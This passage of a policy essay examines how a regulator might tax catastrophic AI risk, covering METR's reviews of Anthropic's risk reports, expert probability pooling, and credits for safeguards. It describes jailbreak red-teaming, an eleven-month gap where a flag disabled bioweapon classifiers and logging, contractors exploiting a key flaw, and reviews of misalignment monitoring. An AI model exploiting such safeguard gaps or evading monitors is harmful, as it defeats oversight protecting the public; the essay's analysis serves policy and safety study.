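In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the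 model had automated any key field. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also shared non-public material for the review.

The rating was probably right, but the developer had not shown that it was. If an auditor of a risk charge approved the figure in such a case, developers would learn that weak evidence is good enough. To reject it, the auditor would need another figure to replace it, and METR did not supply a probability.

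Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious problem for a charge, which cannot be based on a method that gives the same estimate whether the risk is high or low.

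Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they saw some examples that Anthropic left out of the public risk report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's November work went deeper, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spending eleven weeks at Anthropic (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They studied benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

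Anthropic and METR both assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. In August it judged that it had not reached that threshold, but with less confidence than before. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

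METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. If the charge rose at that threshold, the amount Anthropic owed would depend on how the benchmarks were analyzed.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader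 who accepts that METR is honest has to trust its judgment.

METR also tried the same exercise across companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents might start operating without authorization inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR sent each company a private report. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control. A charge would need this kind of comparison, since a developer that grades itself with its own method could owe less than a safer competitor.

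### Is METR independent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited the precedent of government supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too many ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

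METR discloses some of the ties. Some of its staff have strong social connections to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free tokens for running Anthropic's models. Gyges argues that tokens are worth money, and traces part of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to a grantmaker whose main funders invest in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the grantmaker always intended the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

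Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands. The gap matters less for checking one risk estimate than for monitoring a whole company. A review by even a small team can reveal things the company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found some that its own search had missed, and that these contained a fourth security incident.

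METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that it is not a captive reviewer. Its repeated agreement with the final ratings is harder to interpret, because an independent evaluator would also have agreed if the risk was low. Gyges's strongest objection is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who can demand documents and impose penalties and whom the bank cannot remove. Anthropic can end METR's access, which gives METR a reason to be careful about how it criticizes the company even if no one at METR has a conflict of interest. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately once the factories no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

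The terms for independent evaluators have improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that METR's team had started work and would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's internal AI tools, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

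Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Even a fully independent evaluator with full access could not confirm that a risk is "low" if nobody has defined the word.

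### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The law does not require a numerical probability or an independent audit.

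SB 53 defines catastrophe much more broadly than Anthropic does, covering certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. In its February report, Anthropic uses the word for harms such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance documents. The risk of global collapse could be "very low" while the risk of a $1 billion cyberattack is much higher. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

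The European Union comes closest to requiring an estimate that a tax office could use. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, they estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which are the two factors in expected loss. They may give percentages and sums in euros, but they may also use words such as "unlikely" and "high". The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

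The United States has no federal law of this kind. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These evaluators would be much more like bank supervisors than METR is, because a company could not dismiss them.

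### Turning a risk report into a bill

A regulator could not base a charge on any of these documents today. It would first have to define the catastrophe, the period and the unit, and then require every developer to use those definitions. Anthropic's company-wide ratings would suit a charge on companies but not one on models. Each claim in a report like Anthropic's would need a numerical range, and the developer would have to show how the claims combine and which could fail together.

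Someone with the power to reject the evidence would also have to see it. Anthropic redacted METR's work because competitors could use the information. That is a reason to keep it from the public, but not from a regulator bound by secrecy, and tax offices already handle confidential business records. A court hearing an appeal would need the same access. The regulator would also have to appoint the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could replace an evaluator who criticized it.

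Even then, reviews could finish too late. METR published its review of the February report in May, and its November review concerned models from July. Developers release new models every few months, so a developer could replace a model before anyone finished checking the estimate for it. The regulator could collect a provisional charge at release and correct it after the review. But it would need a rule for cases like METR's, in which the reviewer accepts the rating, rejects the evidence and gives no estimate of its own.

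## Which figure to charge on when estimates differ by orders of magnitude

A regulator that rejects a developer's estimate of catastrophic AI risk could ask a panel of experts for a better one, but the experts' estimates would probably be very far apart.

### How far apart the experts are

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of AI systems seizing power and causing an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Carlsmith gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. Twelve reviewers then gave their own totals, which ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, a factor of almost four million. The reviewer with the lowest total differed from Carlsmith mainly on two steps. The reviewer gave a 0.1 percent chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a 0.5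 percent chance that serious failures will grow until humans lose power altogether. Carlsmith gave each a 40 percent chance.

Larger groups disagree less wildly, but still by far too much for a tax office. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, and AI experts about the same events. Hadshar reports their median answers:

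| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio is larger for the nearer date, which is a problem for setting a charge, because the charge would cover a year or a few years of service rather than a century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

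Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people. Their median estimate for 2030 was 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. A regulator could reduce this part of the disagreement by specifying the capabilities of the model being assessed.

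The highest recent figures come from a survey of 272 experts that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5 percent. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than in the tournament, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and many of the respondents had chosen to work on AI risk. The 95 percent interval for the 21.5 percent figure, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the range of individual opinions. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

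All these figures are for AI as a whole. Giving each developer a share of the total would not narrow the range, because 1 percent of an estimate that varies by a factor of 35 varies by the same factor.

### Combining a panel's answers

A regulator could reduce a set of estimates to one number in several ways:

- The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by how many there are.
- The median is the middle estimate.
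- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). The regulator multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For small probabilities, this is roughly the same as averaging the number of zeros.
- An upper percentile is a deliberately high figure. Only 5 percent of the estimates exceed the 95th percentile.

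The estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show how much the choice of figure matters. The table treats "more than 77 percent" as 77 percent and "less than 0.001 percent" as 0.001 percent.

| Rule | All twelve | Without the lowest | Without the two highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 17% | 18% | 6% |
| Median | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. The geometric mean is sensitive to extremes at both ends, so a single expert with a very low estimate could nearly eliminate a charge. Suppose one expert puts a model's risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million. For a $10 trillion loss, the mean gives a charge of $505 million and the geometric mean gives $100 million. If the second expert switches to 1 in a trillion, the mean still gives $500 million, but the geometric mean gives $100,000. Developers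 would therefore have a strong incentive to get such an expert onto the panel. No single extreme estimate can move the median much, but the median also doesn't reflect how high the worst estimates are. If five experts out of eleven raised their estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the median might not change.

The right rule for combining estimates depends on why they differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is right when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. The geometric mean is right when, for instance, both estimates are based on the same evidence. If the experts have independent evidence, the regulator should multiply their odds, after correcting for the probability they all started from. Without that correction, two experts who each say 1 in 10,000 would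 produce a combined estimate of about 1 in 100 million, and a $1 billion charge would fall to $100,000. If both experts started from 1 in 10,000, the corrected estimate is still 1 in 10,000.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and doesn't know whom to trust. It favors the ordinary average, 5.5 percent, over the geometric mean of odds, 3.2 percent. That fits Tammet and colleagues' condition for using the ordinary average, since one of the two experts may have the right picture of the world. The two camps in the tournament look similar, because they discussed the same evidence for months and still disagreed about what it implied. A regulator should therefore probably take the ordinary average across the camps, even if it uses a geometric mean among experts who share a view.

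The main argument for the geometric mean is that it scored slightly better than the arithmetic mean on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But those forecasts ranged from 1 to 99 percent, so the result is little evidence that the geometric mean is better at distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in a million.

Averaging across camps also requires weights. Equal weights on the tournament's two median estimates of catastrophe by 2030 give 0.18 percent. Weighting them by the number of respondents, 88 superforecasters and 30 experts, gives about 0.10 percent. A track record would be a better basis for the weights, but the evidence so far doesn't provide one. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs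 about long-term risk. AI experts had been less wrong than superforecasters about how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't establish that the experts are better at estimating catastrophe.

### The expected loss and its tail

Even one careful estimator will usually have a range. Suppose an estimator's best guess for a model is 1 in a million, with a 5 percent chance that the right figure is above 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the estimator's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that it forms a bell curve when plotted by orders of magnitude. The mean of a lognormal distribution is

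mean = median × e^(s²/2),

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The 95th percentile is 100 times the median, so s = ln(100) / 1.645 = 2.8, and the mean is about 50 times the median. For a $10 trillion loss, the possible charges are:

| Figure | Probability | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median or geometric mean | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million |
| Mean | about 1 in 20,000 | about $500 million |
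| 95th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |

The case for charging on the mean is that a charge is meant to equal the expected loss, which is the mean probability times the damage. If a regulator charged on the median for each of a thousand models with this range of uncertainty, it would collect $10 billion against a total expected loss of about $500 billion.

The objection to charging on the mean is that it depends on the part of the range with the least evidence. In this example, the top 5 percent of the range supplies 88 percent of the mean, and the top 1 percent supplies 68 percent. The top 1 percent begins at a probability of about 1 in 1,500, and no estimator could say much about how likely higher probabilities are. If the regulator treated every value above that point as 1 in 1,500, the charge would fall from about $500 million to $230 million, even though the estimator's best guess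 and 95th percentile would stay the same.

A health economist made a broader case against relying on means in 2022, after surveying 42 people about each step of an argument like Carlsmith's. Conventional averages of their answers put the risk between 10 and 50 percent. The economist simulated the uncertainty in each step, got a best estimate of 1.6 percent, and concluded that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3 percent. One very low probability in a chain of steps makes the total low, so high totals are rare.

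Uncertainty about whether a model's risk is low or high is a good reason to investigate further, but not to charge less. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The model is probably very safe, but the mean risk is about 1 in 10,000, so the charge on a $10 trillion loss should be about $1 billion. The result of a simulation also depends on whether it keeps each person's answers together, as SaferAI's did. Mixing pessimists' answers with optimists' makes extreme totals rarer.

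### Paying for uncertainty

Some regulators might prefer to charge on an upper percentile because the charge then rises with uncertainty. Insurers similarly add a surcharge when a risk is uncertain. A developer charged on the 95th percentile can lower its bill by producing evidence that rules out the worst cases, even if the best guess doesn't change.

The lognormal example shows that this incentive is less reliable than it sounds. Suppose the developer funds an honest study that narrows the range until the 95th percentile is 10 times the median instead of 100 times. If the median stays at 1 in a million, the charge on the 95th percentile falls from $1 billion to $100 million, and the charge on the mean falls more steeply, from about $500 million to $27 million. But the study might reveal that the risk is much higher than expected. Averaged over the study's possible results, the charge on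 the mean stays at about $500 million, while the charge on the 95th percentile rises to about $1.9 billion. The study will probably save the developer money under either rule, but under the percentile rule the small chance of an enormous bill outweighs the likely savings.

The percentile rule works better when the range is fairly narrow. Under the lognormal assumption, if the 95th percentile is less than about 15 times the median, any further narrowing lowers the average charge. A developer that can withdraw its model also has a stronger reason to investigate, since it can avoid the charge after a bad result. But few estimates of catastrophic AI risk are that narrow. The mean is therefore a better basis for the charge, provided the law specifies in advance how estimators must treat the tail. An upper percentile is more useful for deciding whether a model may be released at all.

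### Separating evidence from ignorance

A probability of 1 in a million can mean that experts have good evidence of safety or that they know almost nothing. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting belief and plausibility alongside the probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

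Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. Lohn writes such judgments as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

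Stating certainty of catastrophe, certainty of safety and ignorance as separate figures can show what experts disagree about. Two experts could both give a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, one from 25 percent certainty of catastrophe and 75 percent certainty of safety, and the other from 0.1 percent certainty of catastrophe, 0.3 percent certainty of safety and 99.6 percent ignorance. The first expert thinks the question is well understood, while the second thinks hardly anyone understands it.

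To see whether a charge could use these quantities, suppose that the evidence on a new model supports 1 in a million certainty of catastrophe and 10 percent certainty of safety, and the rest is ignorance. The developer then runs extensive tests, and certainty of safety rises to 50 percent. For a $10 trillion loss, the charges would be:

| Charge base | Before the tests | After the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
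| Belief | $10 million | $10 million |
| Probability, ignoring ignorance | $100 million | $20 million |
| Plausibility | $9 trillion | $5 trillion |

A charge on Belief gives the developer no credit for evidence of safety. Worse, a developer that never looks for dangerous capabilities may never find evidence of danger, which keeps its Belief low. A charge on Plausibility rewards testing, but no company could pay it. A government could count ignorance at a reduced rate, for example by adding 1 in 10,000 of the ignorance to Belief. The charge would then be about $910 million before the tests and $510 million after them. Almost all of both amounts comes from the 1 in 10,000 rate, which is another probability that somebody has to choose.

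Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of catastrophe. If they assign their remaining confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they assign it to safety, the combined Belief is 4.2 percent under one standard rule and 3 percent under another. Lohn calls these "strange and varied outcomes" an important shortcoming, and presents the method mainly as a way to understand and communicate risk. It would suit risk reporting better than calculating a tax. A regulator could, for example, require more tests whenever reported ignorance exceeds a set level.

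### Legal numbers from wide ranges

The US government has already had to choose an official number from a wide range of estimates. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and federal agencies have used it to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. In 2010, a group of agencies ran three economic models of climate change many times and gave each model equal weight. The average was $21 a ton with future damage discounted at 3 percent a year, $5 at 5 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent. The group also published the 95th percentile at the 3 percent rate, $65, to represent unexpectedly severe damage.

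For the social cost of carbon, US officials used the mean estimate as their central figure and an upper percentile to warn of higher damage. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and used higher discount rates, which reduced the central figure to between $1 and about $7 per ton of carbon dioxide. The Biden administration restored a figure of $51 in 2021, and the Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190 in 2023. In 2025, the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using the number unless a law required it.

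New climate research explains some of these changes, but much of the difference came from how heavily officials discounted the future and whether they counted harm to foreigners. A charge on AI risk would raise the same questions. If a quarter of a $10 trillion loss fell on Americans, counting only domestic harm would cut the charge by three quarters, even if the probability stayed the same. The social cost of carbon is mostly used for analysis, so changing it usually doesn't affect what anyone pays, but New York State did use it to set subsidies for nuclear plants.

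In a 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose mean estimates for comparing the risk of reactor accidents with its numerical limits, partly because cost-benefit analysis normally uses means. It still uses means when it judges whether a proposed change to a plant would add too much risk, but it also considers safety margins and backup systems that don't depend on the estimate.

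The commission's estimates have much narrower ranges. In its 1990 study of five plants, the mean frequency of core damage from internal failures at the Surry plant in Virginia was about 4 in 100,000 per year, less than twice the median. Choosing the mean is not very controversial when the two are this close. In the lognormal example, the mean is 50 times the median, so a developer's lawyers would contest the assumptions behind the difference.

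### Charges, permits and an uncertain base

Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities can help a government choose between a charge and permits. In his simplest model, the advantage of a charge over permits is

v × (c − b) / (2c²).

Here v is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of reducing risk, c is how steeply the cost of each further reduction rises, and b is how steeply the benefit of each further reduction falls. A charge is better when c is larger than b.

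If harm is measured as expected loss, each equal reduction in probability is worth the same amount, so b is zero. For a loss of $10 trillion, removing one millionth of probability is worth $10 million, whether it is the first millionth or the fiftieth. If safety work turns out to be more expensive than the regulator expected, a fixed number of permits might force developers to spend $30 million to avoid $10 million of expected loss. Under a charge of $10 million per millionth, they would stop when further safety work cost more than the harm it prevented. The formula therefore favors a charge. A government that considers any total risk above a certain level intolerable would see harm rise sharply at that level, which favors permits.

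The formula leaves out errors about the size of the harm because they affect both kinds of scheme equally, provided they are unrelated to errors about cost. But when the base is an estimate, the quantity changes whenever experts revise the estimate. Suppose ten developers each hold permits for 10 millionths of risk, and a newly discovered method of attack doubles every estimate. They now need permits for 200 millionths, but only 100 exist. The price of permits could soar until the developers halve their estimated risk or withdraw some of their models. Under a charge, their bills would double, which is a large but predictable increase.

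A price ceiling would make permits behave more like a charge in such a crisis. The government would sell as many extra permits as developers wanted at a fixed price, for example $20 million per millionth, even though the total would exceed the cap. If estimates fell and permits became nearly worthless, developers would lose their reason to invest in safety. A price floor would prevent this, because the government would refuse to sell permits below, for example, $5 million. California's carbon market has both. Its first auction, in 2012, had a minimum price of $10 a ton, and the state added a firm ceiling in 2021.

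Carbon markets need limits only on the price, because estimates of emissions don't change by orders of magnitude. Estimates of AI risk can, and the bill changes with them. If permits cost $5 million to $20 million for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and experts revise a model's estimated risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, its developer's bill rises from $5 million to $20 million to between $500 million and $2 billion. The law would therefore also need a minimum probability that every developer of a powerful model pays for, however reassuring its evidence, and a maximum above which the regulator forbids release.

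## How much to reduce the charge for safeguards

Above any minimum charge, a developer's bill would depend on how much of the risk its safeguards remove. Suppose a developer would be charged $1 billion a year for a model's inherent risk, and $50 million of safeguards would remove 90 percent of that risk. A charge on inherent risk would stay at $1 billion, so it gives the developer no reason to buy the safeguards. A charge on residual risk would drop to $100 million, leaving the developer $850 million better off after paying for them.

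The same arithmetic makes every claim about safeguards worth money. A developer that persuades the regulator that its safeguards remove 99 percent of the risk instead of 90 saves another $90 million, whether or not the claim is true. The reduction, or safeguard credit, therefore needs its own evidence and its own place in the formula:

charge = charge on inherent risk × (1 − safeguard credit)

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two arguments that misuse risk is tolerable. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to help an attacker. In a control case, the developer concedes that the model has the skill but argues that safeguards keep the risk tolerable. Only a control case should earn credit for safeguards, because a lack of skill already lowers the inherent risk. Jurkovic and colleagues judged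 Anthropic's risk to be low mainly because its models' capabilities are limited. If inability also earned safeguard credit, a developer in that position could carry an unearned discount over to its next, more capable model.

### Layers that fail together

Developers usually stack several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and ban suspicious users. If f₁ is the share of attempts that get past the first layer, f₂ the share of those that get past the second, and so on, then

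share that gets through = f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

The three independent safeguards considered earlier, which each fail 10 percent of the time, would cut the $1 billion charge to $1 million.

Independence is the weak point. If a shared fault disables all three layers at once with probability c, the formula becomes

share that gets through = c + (1 − c) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

If the chance of a shared fault is 5 percent, about 1 attempt in 20 gets through and the charge is $51 million. Adding a fourth layer that stops 90 percent of attempts would then save the developer less than $1 million, while halving the chance of a shared fault would save it $25 million. A regulator that assumed the layers fail independently would not lower the charge for fixing the shared fault.

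Theft of a model's weights is also a shared fault, because the thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans. Mowshowitz points out that nation-state attackers are still out of scope for Anthropic's security for its weights. If a spy agency had a 1 percent chance of stealing a model each year, a 99.9 percent credit would be far too large, however well the classifiers worked.

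### Eleven months without classifiers

The same fault affected Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers for most of a year. In February 2026, Anthropic based its "very low" risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons partly on the protections for its more capable models. These included real-time classifiers, fixes for any bypasses it found, manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and controls against theft.

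The August report revealed that the blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which contractors use to rate and test models. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so suspicious exchanges never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

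A regulator looking at a diagram of this system would have seen blocking, logging and review as separate layers. One setting disabled all three.

Anthropic then used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the gap for misuse. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

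The review is good evidence that no disaster was under way, although a model may miss an attacker who splits a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. The review is weaker evidence about the risk Anthropic had been running. Anthropic thought the discovery made other unknown gaps of the same kind more likely. It acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms in its February report, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". If "low" means ten times as much risk as "very low", a charge based on the original rating would have been a tenth of the right amount.

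Reducing the credit by the share of traffic that bypassed the classifiers would be too lenient, because attackers look for places where safeguards are missing. Anthropic conceded, for example, that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Suppose safeguards let through 5 percent of attempts on every protected route, but 10 percent of attackers find an unprotected one. The share that gets through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5 percent, nearly three times the rate on protected routes, even if the unprotected route carries very little of the traffic.

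A few contractors on the same platforms also exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

### How testers measure a safeguard

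The main test of a safeguard is red teaming, in which people try to defeat it on the developer's behalf. Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, a general method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. They record how long this takes, which is more informative than the share of attempts the safeguard blocks. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds and nothing stops an attacker from trying again, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 700 tries.

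By this measure, safeguards have improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best-protected models required longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found a way around every tested system's safeguards, and protection varied widely.

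The AI Security Institute's results from 2026 are mixed. In February, it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had spent about six hours getting OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. The institute shares its findings so that companies can fix the flaws. This helps users, but it also means that a test score often applies to safeguards the developer has since changed.

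The score also depends on who does the testing. Anthropic runs its own attack tests and a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. But Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that the AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If a bounty program receives few reports, the safeguard may be strong, or few skilled people may have tried to break it.

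*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn an estimate of the time needed to break a safeguard into a probability. In its hypothetical case, a developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers, who are paid for success and have no stake in the company, try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards) and plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. It assesses account bans separately and adds the time that a banned attacker would lose.

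The developer then estimates the expected damage R from

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Safeguards work by delaying attackers, so someone who needs a certain number of answers has the same chance of success as without safeguards, but must first spend the extra time that the red team measured.

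An invented example shows how this would set a credit. It uses the same two attempts a year and $100 billion of damage as the earlier biological attack. With an unprotected model, an attacker who works for 60 days has a 5 percent chance of success, and 40 percent of attackers would work that long. The expected damage is 2 × $100 billion × 0.4 × 0.05 = $4 billion a year. The red team finds that safeguards add 60 days to the work. If only 10 percent of attackers would work for 120 days, expected damage falls to $1 billion and the credit is 75 percent. If 30 percent would, it falls to $3 billion and the credit is 25 percent. The red-team result is the same in both cases, so the credit depends on how long attackers are willing to work, which no test of the model can measure.

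Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it covers only novices with less than $30,000. When they simulate a sudden collapse of all safeguards using example figures, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that corrects problems within one month would be in time. That reasoning suits attacks that need weeks of help from the AI, but it would not protect against an attack that needs only a few answers.

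Their argument also requires the developer to keep its safeguards in place throughout the deployment. Anthropic did not meet this condition on its feedback platforms for eleven months, and requests from 50,000 people never reached the classifiers. Even if the classifiers had passed every red-team test, the results would not have applied to those requests.

### What banks and nuclear plants get credit for

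Bank regulators have long given credit for protection that might fail. A bank must hold capital against its loans, and it can hold less if the borrower has pledged collateral. Under the standards of the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, the bank first discounts the collateral in case its price falls before the bank can sell it. In the simplest case,

exposure = loan − collateral × (1 − discount).

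The standard discount on collateral is 4 percent for long-term bonds of the safest governments and 20 percent for shares in a main stock index. A $100 million loan backed by $100 million of such shares therefore counts as a $20 million exposure. Shares in the borrower's own company don't reduce the exposure at all, because the same trouble that kept the borrower from repaying would also make the shares lose their value.

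The Basel rules also reduce the credit for protection that ends before the loan does. A guarantee with two years left on a five-year loan counts for about 37 percent of its value, and one with three months left counts for nothing.

A discount on safeguards has a convenient interpretation. If tests show that a share f of the risk gets through, and the regulator reduces the credit by a discount h, the developer pays

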